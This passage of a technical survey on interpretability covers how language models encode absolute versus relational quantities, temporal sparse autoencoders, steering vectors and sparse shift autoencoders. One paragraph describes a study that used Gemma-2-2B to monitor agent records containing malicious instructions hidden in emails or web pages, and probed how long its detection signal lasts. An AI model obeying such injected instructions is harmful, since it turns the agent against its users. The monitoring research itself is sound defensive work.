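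Yuchi and colleagues also didn't edit any activations, so they can't show that the models use the comparison. The models' answers suggest they often fail to use it. The comparison probes were 93.5% to 98.9% accurate, but the models answered only 50% to 70% of questions correctly. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. Adding the comparison probe's error to the training loss raised average accuracy after fine-tuning from 91.6% to 94.8%, but slightly reduced accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

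*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models taking both images and text as input could judge whether an image and a list contained the same number of items, even when they couldn't name that number. The comparison depends on some record of each quantity, so a model may still encode an absolute value that it fails to state.

### Distances in a parse tree and maps between words

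The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, measures a relation between two words in a sentence. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The probe learns a matrix $B$ so that, for word activations $h_i$ and $h_j$,

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{distance in the tree}.$$

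Wattenberg and Viégas describe the finding that this works in a middle layer of BERT, an early transformer.

The squared distance can arise from a simple absolute code. In "The cat chased mice", "cat" and "mice" depend on "chased", and "the" depends on "cat". Suppose that each link has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and each word stores the sum of the links between it and "chased":

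| Word | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| chased | $0$ |
| cat | $e_1$ |
| the | $e_1 + e_2$ |
| mice | $e_3$ |

The difference between "the" and "mice" is $e_1 + e_2 - e_3$, which has a squared length of 3, matching the three links between them in the tree. "The" and "cat" differ by $e_2$, which has a squared length of 1. Each activation records only a word's own place in the tree, so the relational quantity may come from the probe's subtraction and not from the model.

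Linear relation decoding is relational in a different sense. It looks for a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that turn the activation for a subject, such as a country, into the activation for a related object, such as its capital:

$$t_{\text{object}} \approx A\,t_{\text{subject}} + b.$$

Wattenberg and Viégas explain that $A$ and $b$ depend only on the relation, so the same map should work for every country. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues found evidence for such maps in language models, but only for some relations. Word analogies based on a constant difference are the special case in which $A$ leaves the vector unchanged. In general, the map extracts one fact about the subject from the subject's activation. No part of that activation has to represent a difference, so a "relation" in the everyday sense can have an absolute code.

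### Line breaking turns two counts into a difference

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Anthropic's study of line breaking, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how a language model computes a difference between values and uses it to make a decision. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prose wrapped at fixed maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. To predict the next break, the model needs the number of characters already on the line, the maximum width and the length of the next word. The input doesn't include any of these explicitly, because each token reaches the model as an arbitrary number.

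In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" takes 4 characters with its space, so it fits. "Aluminum" takes 9, so the model should break the line first.

**The model first counts the characters since the last line break.** In the first two layers, attention heads estimate this count from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. A linear probe then predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than lying along one direction, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover this curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges get wider as the count grows.

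Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this count by replacing the part of the activation that represents the true count with the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. Deleting them greatly increased the model's error only when the next token was a line break.

The model stores the line width at each line break, where it records the length of the line that has just ended. Attention can then compare the count at the current token with the width at an earlier line break. Gurnee and colleagues report that, before this comparison, the representations of matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain attention heads, which they call boundary heads, rotate the count and width curves so that they line up, with cosine similarities close to 1. The alignment is offset, so a count of $i$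 matches a width slightly larger than $i$.

A simplified version with circles shows why rotation produces a difference. Let the count $i$ and the width $w$ each determine an angle, at 2 degrees per character, and let the head turn the count by an extra $c$ characters. The attention score is the inner product of the two vectors:

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(2^\circ \times (w - i - c)\big).$$

The score depends only on $w - i$, the number of characters left on the line. If $c = 8$, the score is 1 for 42 characters on a 50-character line and for 92 characters on a 100-character line, where 8 characters are left in both cases. It falls to 0.91 for 30 characters on a 50-character line. The model's curves have more dimensions than a circle, so they can have a sharper peak.

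If the model stored each value along a single direction, attention would multiply the two values. The product would be 2,100 for 42 and 50, and 9,200 for 92 and 100, even though both lines have 8 characters left. The curved codes for the absolute values therefore let the model compare the two values.

A single head's score is still ambiguous, because the cosine is symmetric about its peak. In the circle example, a head tuned to 11 remaining characters gives equal scores for 5 and 17. Gurnee and colleagues found a head that similarly fails to distinguish these two values. The model resolves the ambiguity by combining several heads with different offsets. Their summed output forms a new code for the characters remaining, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

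**This new code is relational and affects the output.** If the character count and the line width both rise by 10, the number of characters remaining stays the same. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the code for the true number remaining with the code for another number, the probability of a line break changed as expected. The boundary heads respond mainly near the end of a line, where the next word might not fit.

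Near its end, the network represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is the clearest case of a language model computing a difference from absolute values to make a decision. The researchers located both values, showed how the weights combine them, and changed the output by editing the difference. The evidence for the number comparisons in the previous examples comes only from probes.

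Whether the character count is absolute depends on the comparison, because the count starts from the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues disrupted the model's measurements by inserting "@@", a string that marks a section in records of code changes. Some attention heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to "@@", and the model stopped predicting a line break where it had given one a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had a smaller effect.

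Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find this mechanism with probes and edits. They made little progress, partly because they trained the probes on a mixture of position and line width and didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. They learned from the sparse features which quantities to look for, but they had to vary the text systematically to tell many of these features apart.

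The choice of texts also matters in replications. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found linear codes for the character count in several open models, with an R² of 0.868 in Gemma-2-9B but only 0.363 in GPT-2. However, T-Tech used a line width of 150 characters throughout, so the space left on a line was always 150 minus the count, and a linear probe can't distinguish the two. Separating them requires texts with different widths, as in the original study.

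Todd and colleagues did vary the line width, from 1 to 300 characters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B so that its internal representation of the character count moved closer to an ideal curve, again without training on its predictions. Its average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training. This supports the idea that a better absolute count helps with the later comparison. As with the months, though, the training may also have changed other parts of the model.

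### The code varies with the task and the layer

A model can also turn changes into an absolute value. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on walks through a grid, written as place names and moves such as "NORTH". Each move is a change, and adding up the moves gives a position. In a model trained to continue random walks, linear probes recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.93 by layer 8 of 12.

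Baumgartner and colleagues then erased the activations of all earlier moves at different layers. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, erasing them in early layers reduced accuracy to almost zero, but erasing them from layer 8 onwards had no effect. By that layer, the model had stored what it needed in a form that no longer depended on the individual moves. Models trained to find shortest paths continued to depend on the moves in every layer, even after fine-tuning on random walks. The task a model is trained on can therefore determine whether it converts moves into a position.

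In another spatial study, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) probed language models for relative position in descriptions such as "A is left of B", and for coordinates in lists of movements. For English prompts, the best R² in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.37 for relative position and 0.40 for coordinates, although the paper elsewhere gives about 0.25 for coordinates. In the base version of the model, the scores were 0.31 for relative position and 0.17 for coordinates. These scores are hard to compare because the two labels came from different tasks, so a higher score could reflect an easier task rather than a tendency to encode position in that form. An and colleagues also report that interventions can affect the answers, but that the models make limited use of the spatial information.

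The following table compares the main results. A probe score in one row isn't directly comparable with a score for a different task.

| Quantity | Kind | Model | Result | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the world map | Absolute | Llama-2-70B | R² 0.911 | Edits to individual neurons |
| Size of a number | Absolute | Mistral-7B | R² above 0.998 on artificial prompts | None from this probe; edits to early layers in Cacioli's study |
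| Which number is larger | Relational | Seven open models | 93.5–98.9% accuracy | No activation edits |
| Position on a grid | Absolute | GPT-2, random walks | R² about 0.93 | Erasing earlier moves |
| Characters on the line | Absolute | Claude 3.5 Haiku | R² 0.985 | Replacing the count |
| Characters remaining | Relational | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two dimensions capture 92% of variance | Replacing the remaining count |

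These results don't support a general preference for either kind of code. They fit a simpler account in which a model computes the quantity its next step needs. For line breaks, it needs the count and the width before it can compute the room left on the line. On the grid, it starts with moves and needs to compute a position. Relational features therefore come later in the first task and earlier in the second, so we can't tell from a layer's depth alone whether its features will be absolute or relational.

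None of the studies that probe for both absolute and relative quantities compares them cleanly at a single activation. Yuchi and colleagues come closest, but they read the two at different positions. A direct test would read both sizes and their ratio at the end of the question, then check whether multiplying both sizes by the same factor leaves the answer unchanged, as in the earlier temperature example.

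## Sparse features across a text: what is predictable and what is new

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) involves an assumption about time that affects which features the SAE finds. So although SAEs need no labels, they may not be a more neutral way than probes to find out whether activations encode levels or changes.

### A penalty that ignores the order of the text

A standard SAE encodes the activation at each position separately. For a text with activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training looks for a dictionary $D$ and codes $z_t$ that minimise

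$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \lVert x_t - Dz_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \Big),$$

where $R$ is the sparsity penalty, usually the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Lubana and colleagues point out that the penalty works like a prior in Bayesian statistics, a belief about the codes that we hold before seeing any activations. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this prior, so adding penalties over positions is the same as multiplying probabilities:

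$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

Under this prior, the features at one position are independent of the features at every other position. Shuffling the positions wouldn't change the loss. If a feature for "this text is in French" has a strength of 1 at 1,000 positions in a row, it adds $1{,}000\lambda$ to the loss, as much as 1,000 unrelated features that each appear once with strength 1. A prior that allowed for continuity would penalize the French feature less, because its presence is predictable after the first few positions.

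Instead of a penalty, some SAEs fix the number of active features, either at each position (TopK) or on average over a batch (BatchTopK). Lubana and colleagues prove that the same independence holds for these, and that all the standard designs assume an equally sparse code at the start of a text and 500 tokens later. To check this assumption, they estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position, using the average squared cosine between activations from different texts. If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the estimate is $k$. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose steadily with position, but it stayed almost constant when they shuffled the positions.

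Limiting the number of active features can also make gradual change look abrupt. With the same 20 features active, an SAE can only produce points in a 20-dimensional region. If nearby activations vary in more than 20 dimensions, the SAE has to switch to different features for some of them to reconstruct them all accurately. An analyst would then see features turn on and off even though the activation had barely changed.

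However, the sparsity penalty is only a prior against features that stay active through a long passage. An SAE will still learn such a feature if leaving it out would cause enough reconstruction error.

### How much the context explains

Lubana and colleagues measured how much an activation shares with its context. They subtracted the average activation over many texts, then found the weighted sum of earlier activations closest to the current one. With 500 earlier tokens, this sum captured up to 80% of the variance.

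Some of the 80% comes from having 500 vectors to combine. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so even 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance on average. The method also uses the current activation to choose the weights, so the 80% is the most that any weighted sum of those 500 vectors could achieve, rather than a forecast. But 80% is far above 22%, which is good evidence that activations repeat a lot of what earlier ones contain.

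### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues designed a dictionary method, Temporal Feature Analysis, that separates this repeated content from the rest. (The conference version of the paper calls the method "Temporal SAE", a name that another method in this section also uses.) It describes each activation as the sum of a predictable part and a novel part, both built from one dictionary $D$:

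$$x_t \approx Dz_{p,t} + Dz_{n,t}.$$

The first step finds the predictable code. An encoder $\phi$, which consists of a linear map and a ReLU, converts each activation into a list of feature strengths. An attention layer then compares the current list with the earlier ones and mixes the earlier ones according to how well they match:

$$z_{p,t} = \text{Attention}\big(\phi(D^\top x_t);\ \phi(D^\top x_1), \dots, \phi(D^\top x_{t-1})\big).$$

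The second step subtracts the predictable part from the activation and encodes the remainder with an ordinary sparse encoder $\sigma$, such as TopK:

$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - Dz_{p,t})\big).$$

Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention layer together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t}) \Big).$$

Only the novel code has to be sparse, so French features can stay active in the predictable code throughout a long French passage.

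The novel part is a prediction error, like the error signals in predictive coding, not the difference from the previous activation. If the hourly temperature alternates between 20 and 25 degrees, subtracting the previous hour gives +5, −5, +5 and so on. But at hour 4, attention can select hour 2, which was also 25 degrees, leaving a remainder of zero. Similarly, a character who returns to a text after 200 tokens may be largely predictable from the earlier mention, even if the preceding sentence was about something else.

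"Predictable" here has the weak meaning that something can be rebuilt from the past, even if nobody could have foreseen it. In the example, attention selected hour 2 based on the known temperature at hour 4. If hour 4 had been 20 degrees, attention would have selected hour 1 or hour 3, and the remainder would again have been zero.

### What the two parts contain

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared it with standard SAEs. Its reconstructions explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, almost the same as a BatchTopK SAE (72%, 79% and 75%). A version trained with only the predictable part explained 29% to 40%.

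The two parts contribute in very different ways:

| Text | Predictable: share of norm | Novel: share of norm | Predictable: variance explained | Novel: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76.2% | 23.5% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Web text | 80.5% | 19.5% | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Code | 74.2% | 26.0% | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The predictable part makes up most of the reconstruction's length (its norm) but explains little of the variance. This is possible because variance measures only departures from the mean. For example, if four temperatures are 293, 294, 294 and 298 kelvins, a constant estimate of 295 is close to all four but explains none of the variation among them. Likewise, a large component that is the same in every activation would add to the norm of the predictable part without carrying any information about the text.

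Lubana and colleagues consider the predictable part's share of the norm consistent with the earlier figure of 80%. But they calculated the earlier figure after subtracting the mean, so the two figures measure different things. The earlier method could also assign any weights to the 500 past activations, while the attention layer is more restricted.

The split between the parts also depends on training. The reconstruction error depends only on their sum, so either part can account for the same share of the activation. The novel part contributed most of the reconstruction early in training, and the predictable part contributed most later. In Llama-3.1-8B, the novel part often suddenly became dominant again, until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK. They suggest a loss that would require the predictable part to reconstruct as much as it can alone and the novel part to reconstruct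 only the remainder. Until someone tests this loss, the percentages in the table describe one way of dividing the activations, not a fixed property of the model.

The predictable and novel codes share a dictionary but mostly use different entries. About 2,000 entries serve mainly the predictable code and about 8,000 mainly the novel code, so an analyst can't generally expect a single entry to show a concept as novel at its first mention and predictable afterwards. The predictable code also varies along fewer effective dimensions, about 20 to 30 compared with about 400 for the novel code.

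**Standard SAE features resemble the novel code more than the predictable one.** To show this, Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the activations for each story into slow and fast components, with the cut-off set so that each had half the energy. They measured whether the same pairs of positions were similar in each code, using a score where 1 means that the two patterns of similarity match completely.

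| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Standard SAEs therefore capture some of the slow context, but they favour the parts of the activation that change quickly.

### Stories, ambiguous sentences and a hidden map

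The predictable code should stay similar within one scene and change when the next begins. Lubana and colleagues tested this on 50 short stories, written by GPT-5, in which events change suddenly. In one, two girls are looking at the stars when one of them opens a laptop, and the text turns into Python code. They report that the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event than when they came from different events. When they grouped tokens by their SAE codes, the groups tended to contain repeats of the same word, such as "and", from all over a story.

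They also reduced each code to three dimensions and measured how much its path winds over the course of a story. In one example, the score was 2.8 for the predictable code, 98.2 for the novel code and between 87 and 1,069 for the SAEs. The raw activations scored 76.9, so the smooth path appears only after the method separates out the novel part.

The evidence from grammar is weaker. In the sentence "The old man the boat", most readers take "man" for a noun and realise only at the end that it is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They reasoned that if a code represents both possible readings, the similarity between verb and subject should be the same in both types of sentence. This similarity was nearly equal across the two types for the predictable code (0.47 and 0.44), but not for the BatchTopK SAE (0.05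 and 0.44).

But a code that didn't represent the ambiguity would also give equal similarities. Because the model processes text from left to right, "the boat" can't affect its activation at "man", so the code at that word can't reflect a corrected reading. The predictable code linked the verb more closely to the object than to the subject, but so did the BatchTopK SAE.

Lubana and colleagues tested whether the model uses the predictable code. They placed nine unrelated words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words. The model could learn the grid's layout only from this text, and its predictions came to follow that layout. The main dimensions of the predictable code reproduced the grid, while the other codes did so only partly. They then replaced the code at the last token with the code for another word on the grid. For four of the nine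 words, the model's predictions shifted to that word's neighbours. Editing the novel code worked for two of these four, and editing the SAE codes had essentially no such effect. This is decent evidence that the model uses something in the predictable code, but it comes from a single artificial task, and the edit failed for five of the nine words.

### A fast feature need not be a change feature

Activations seem to hold both slowly changing context and quickly changing information about recent tokens, and ordinary SAE features tend to capture the latter. This doesn't show that those features are relational, because absolute features can change quickly too. A feature for the word "cat" turns on at "cat" and off at the next word, but it is absolute because it depends only on the current token. A feature for "first mention of a cat" would change just as quickly, but it would be relational. Mentioning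 the cat twice would distinguish the two, because only the "cat" feature would turn on the second time.

Natural text makes the comparison harder because repetition, continuity of meaning and predictability often occur together. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that repeated words can make a feature look stable and that an important contrast in meaning can be predictable. It recommends experiments that vary these three properties separately and measure both the effects of interventions and how the features are organised.

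Temporal Feature Analysis also does not show that the language model computes prediction errors, because the added attention layer makes the prediction and the method subtracts it. Every feature in the novel code is relational by construction, since its strength depends on how much of the activation the context has already explained. Lubana and colleagues labelled these features with the usual automated procedure and got ordinary names such as "optimism", "university" and "slang". These names don't show that a feature is relational, even though a "university" feature could be weaker at the second mention of a university than at the first.

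*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) provides more direct evidence about what the model stores. Using ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, the paper measured how far the activation moved along a feature's direction when that feature became active, and how much of this rise remained at later tokens. The rise faded gradually, and more slowly in natural documents than in texts spliced together from sentences of different documents.

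Luo and colleagues then tried to improve the SAE's reconstruction at each position by adding a weighted copy of the feature strengths from an earlier position. This reduced the error when the strengths came from the same document, but not when they came from shuffled text. The best weights were mostly positive.

If the model marked a topic only where it began, later activations would contain no further signal along that direction, and the best weights would be around zero. The positive weights suggest that the model keeps some of the signal and that the SAE's code omits part of it. Some SAE features may therefore look like change features only because the sparsity limit removes a weaker, lasting signal, even though the model still stores the level.

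### Assumptions and untested cases

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their method still assumes that the novel code is independent over time, though it no longer assumes this of the whole code. But new information often comes in clusters. When a new character enters a story, the next few sentences usually add several new facts about that character, so novelty at one token makes novelty at the next more likely.

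The method also predicts with a single attention layer, so anything that such a layer can't work out from the past counts as novel. For instance, if a text lists a number sequence whose rule takes several steps to compute, the next number is fully determined but could still appear in the novel part. A stronger predictor would move the boundary between the predictable and novel parts, even if the language model stayed the same.

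The results may not hold in every layer. In layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about four fifths of the way through the network, the novel part eventually explained most of the activation. Lubana and colleagues suggest that later layers discard context no longer needed to predict the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs might suit those layers well. Their other Llama results resembled those for Gemma, but the SAEs used for comparison hadn't finished training. The researchers left systematic interventions on the novel features to future work.

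### Other dictionaries that use time

Other methods try to recover the slow features directly instead of separating out prediction errors. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, which should change little between neighbouring tokens. These features first reconstruct as much of the activation as they can, and the remaining 80% then fill in the details. An extra term in the loss encourages steadiness:

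$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}.$$

Here $z_t^{(i)}$ holds the high-level feature strengths at position $t$ of text $i$, $s$ is cosine similarity, and $j$ runs over all the texts in a batch. The term is small when neighbouring tokens have similar codes and tokens from different texts don't. Without the comparison between texts, features that never changed would satisfy it perfectly. (The full loss also includes the same comparison in the other direction.)

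On Gemma-2-2B, this dictionary explained 75% of the variance, the same as a similar SAE without the extra term. Probes on its features were better at identifying a passage's topic and which exam question a token came from, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues spliced unrelated texts together, some features stayed active after the subject had changed. The encoder receives only one activation at a time, so these activations must have contained information about the earlier text.

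The results depend on the timescale the researcher chooses. In tests on Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier token instead of its neighbour. Accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying the exam question and fell by 0.10 for identifying parts of speech.

Luo and colleagues' attempt to repeat the work had mixed results. They used Bhalla and colleagues' measure of how abruptly features change, on which lower scores mean smoother features:

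| Model | Study | High-level features | Low-level features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |

On Pythia, the supposedly steady features changed more abruptly than the others. Luo and colleagues also found no clear difference between the two groups in how long their signals lasted.

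In their own method, each feature learns its timescale during training. A feature has a sparse input $a_t$ at each token and a state $h_t$ that carries over:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)a_t.$$

In this equation, $\lambda$ is the feature's persistence, not the weight of a penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an isolated input has almost disappeared after ten tokens, while with $\lambda = 0.99$ about 37% of it remains after 100. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states $h_t$, but the sparsity limit applies only to the inputs $a_t$. Rearranging the equation gives $(1-\lambda)a_t = h_t - \lambda h_{t-1}$, which has the same form as the prediction error for a slowly varying signal, $x_t - rx_{t-1}$. The dictionary therefore represents each feature both as a level, $h_t$, and as the new input that updates that level, $a_t$.

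Most features were fast, and a few were very slow. The slowest features identified the subject of a passage almost as well as features that Luo and colleagues had selected using subject labels. But the slowest features were harder to describe from the tokens that activated them. Automated labels scored 0.79 for the slowest 1% of features in Gemma and 0.89 for the fastest half.

This difference matters for monitoring. Luo and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to monitor records of another model's work as an agent, some of which contained a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. They trained a probe at the end of the suspect text to detect the instruction, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. The fast features and ordinary SAE features gave the strongest signal at first, but their accuracy later fell towards chance. The signal from the slow features lasted longer. Editing the activations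 along the slow features' directions also had the largest effect on whether Gemma reported an attack. This shows an effect on the monitor, not on the agent that read the instruction.

Luo and colleagues also criticise Temporal Feature Analysis for its complexity. Its attention layer adds about a billion parameters, while their method adds about 16,000. They report that it still reconstructs activations less accurately than their method at an equal budget, but they left it out of their main comparison because its predictable code isn't sparse, which makes the standard scores hard to compare.

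Encouraging steady features may have a drawback. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained probes to recognise actions from SAE features. A loss that rewarded steadiness between frames concentrated the useful information in a few features. Removing the ten most important features cut accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, whereas removing the top 50 from a standard SAE cut it only from 19.1% to 16.3%.

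Image generators raise a related problem because they work in steps, each of which removes some noise. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) applies sparse coding to the residuals of the transitions between steps. Using a separate dictionary for each step was best for locating when a change happened, but only dictionaries shared across steps could follow a feature from one step to the next.

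No design has yet proved best for every purpose. *Crosscoding Through Time* introduces six tasks for comparing methods, along with temporal crosscoders, which look for features across several positions of a text at once. The crosscoders did best on both synthetic tasks but on only two of the four realistic ones. They detected backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs. Backtracking is a change from the earlier reasoning, so a method that encodes one position at a time is at a disadvantage in detecting it.

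## Methods that subtract one activation from another

Temporal Feature Analysis subtracts a prediction from each activation. Most methods that work on differences are simpler and subtract one activation from another, where the two come from different texts, tokens or models. These methods often work well, but subtraction works just as well on a network that stores only absolute values, so their success doesn't show that networks encode differences.

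### Word analogies and steering vectors

The oldest example comes from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that many relations between words correspond to roughly constant differences between their vectors. For instance, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". The four vectors roughly form a parallelogram, so we can complete an analogy by computing the missing corner.

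Later work suggested that the parallelogram is a poor model of how people complete analogies, and that a preference for similar words often explains their answers better. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and Zhu, 2026) compared people's and language models' answers to the same problems. Raters preferred the models' answers, which also fitted the parallelogram better. This supports the parallelogram as an account of good analogies, but the study examined the models' written answers, not their activations.

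*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests analogies between whole sequences. In the embeddings of trained models, the sequence closest to the predicted corner was the right one 99.2% of the time. The paper attributes this to a code in which each item at each position contributes its own vector. Let $u_{a,1}$ be the vector for item $a$ in position 1. Then

$$[a\,b] - [c\,b] = (u_{a,1} + u_{b,2}) - (u_{c,1} + u_{b,2}) = u_{a,1} - u_{c,1},$$

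and $[a\,d] - [c\,d]$ gives the same result. The analogy holds exactly, although every vector in the code depends on a single item in a single place. No part of it stores a relation between $a$ and $c$.

Researchers also use differences to control models. A steering vector is a vector that they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The standard recipe, difference-in-means, takes a set $P$ of activations from texts with some property and a set $N$ from texts without it:

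$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h \in P} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h \in N} h.$$

Features that are equally common in both sets cancel on average, but any difference between the sets remains, even an accidental one. If the polite texts in a sample are also longer, the vector for politeness will partly encode length. Activation Addition, a simpler version, uses only one pair of prompts, so it can't average out accidental differences between them.

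Difference-in-means is still regularly used. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a foundational baseline, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as a simple and well-supported method. In AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and prompting the model outperformed both. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the first result. It used labelled Stack Exchange posts to match SAE features to concepts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but not as well as prompting. The improvement depended on labels, which difference-in-means already uses.

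A difference vector can identify a concept well but steer the model poorly. In Wattenberg and Viégas's hypothetical layer, toxicity lies along $v$ for the current token and $Av$ for the previous one. Toxic and harmless texts differ along both directions, so difference-in-means mixes the two in proportions that depend on the texts. If later layers rely mainly on one direction, the best vector for detecting toxicity won't be the best one for controlling it.

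### Sparse Shift Autoencoders

Differences are easiest to interpret when two texts differ in only one way, but such pairs are hard to collect. Joshi and colleagues designed Sparse Shift Autoencoders (SSAEs) for pairs that differ in several unknown ways.

They assume the linear representation hypothesis in the form $z = Ac$, where $z$ is an activation, $c$ lists the concept strengths and each column of the matrix $A$ is the direction for one concept. If a second text has concept strengths $\tilde c$, the difference between the two activations is

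$$\delta^z = \tilde z - z = A(\tilde c - c) = A\delta^c,$$

where $\delta^c$ is the concept shift. For the two descriptions of spectacles from earlier, with made-up strengths, it looks like this:

| Concept | First text | Second text | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretty rather than ugly | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Pink | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Round | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Metallic | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Frame | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference vector is $-2a_{\text{pretty}} - a_{\text{pink}} + a_{\text{metallic}}$. The directions for "round" and "frame" cancel, so three concepts are enough to describe it.

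Subtraction also makes the mathematics easier. A language model may represent far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, in which case inverting $A$ cannot recover all the concept values $c$ from the activation $z$. But a set of pairs may involve changes in only a few hundred concepts. The columns of $A$ for those concepts can be linearly independent, which makes it possible to recover how much each concept changed from the difference between the activations.

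An SSAE has a linear encoder and a linear decoder, each with added constants:

$$\hat\delta^c = W_e(\delta^z - b_d) + b_e, \qquad \hat\delta^z = W_d\hat\delta^c + b_d.$$

Unlike a standard SAE, it has no ReLU, so a single latent can be positive for warming and negative for cooling. Training minimises the average reconstruction error, subject to a limit on how many concepts change per pair:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta^z - \hat\delta^z\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\delta^c\rVert_0 \le \beta.$$

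Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries. Gradient descent can't optimize this count directly, so in practice Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of absolute values instead.

### When the method recovers the true concepts

Without the sparsity limit, the method can recover the concept shifts only up to an invertible linear map, so each latent might be a mixture of several concepts. Even this requires that the code be linear, that the directions of the varying concepts be linearly independent, and that the shifts in the data span every direction of variation. For example, if pink and metallic always changed in the same proportion, no method could tell them apart using these differences alone.

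The shifts are identifiable up to order and scale, given the sparsity limit and one further assumption about the variety of pairs. The assumption is that, for any concept, every other concept changes in at least one pair that leaves the first unchanged. This holds if some pairs change "pretty" and "pink", some change "pink" and "metallic", and the rest change "pretty" and "metallic", even though no pair changes only one concept. It fails if "pretty" and "pink" always change together.

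The assumption also requires the sizes of the shifts to vary continuously. Suppose instead that two on/off concepts each shift by +1 or −1 and usually change together. A dictionary could replace them with half their sum and half their difference. It would then represent a joint change with one active latent instead of two, so the wrong dictionary would be sparser than the true one. If the sizes vary continuously, two shifts almost never cancel exactly, and mixing concepts can only add active latents. Language and grammatical gender, two of the concepts in the experiments, look more like on/off concepts, although Joshi and colleagues note that a weaker technical condition is also sufficient.

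When all the assumptions hold, each column of the decoder is a steering vector for one concept. Adding the column for concept $k$ to an activation gives $A(c + \lambda e_k)$, which changes only that concept, by an amount $\lambda$. The sign of $\lambda$ is undetermined, so a column might turn English into French or French into English. The proof also sets $\beta$ to the true average number of changes per pair, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

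### Recovery scores and steering

Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they found the latent that correlated best with it, then averaged these correlations across concepts. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. GemmaScope, in the table below, is a public set of SAEs trained on large amounts of general text.

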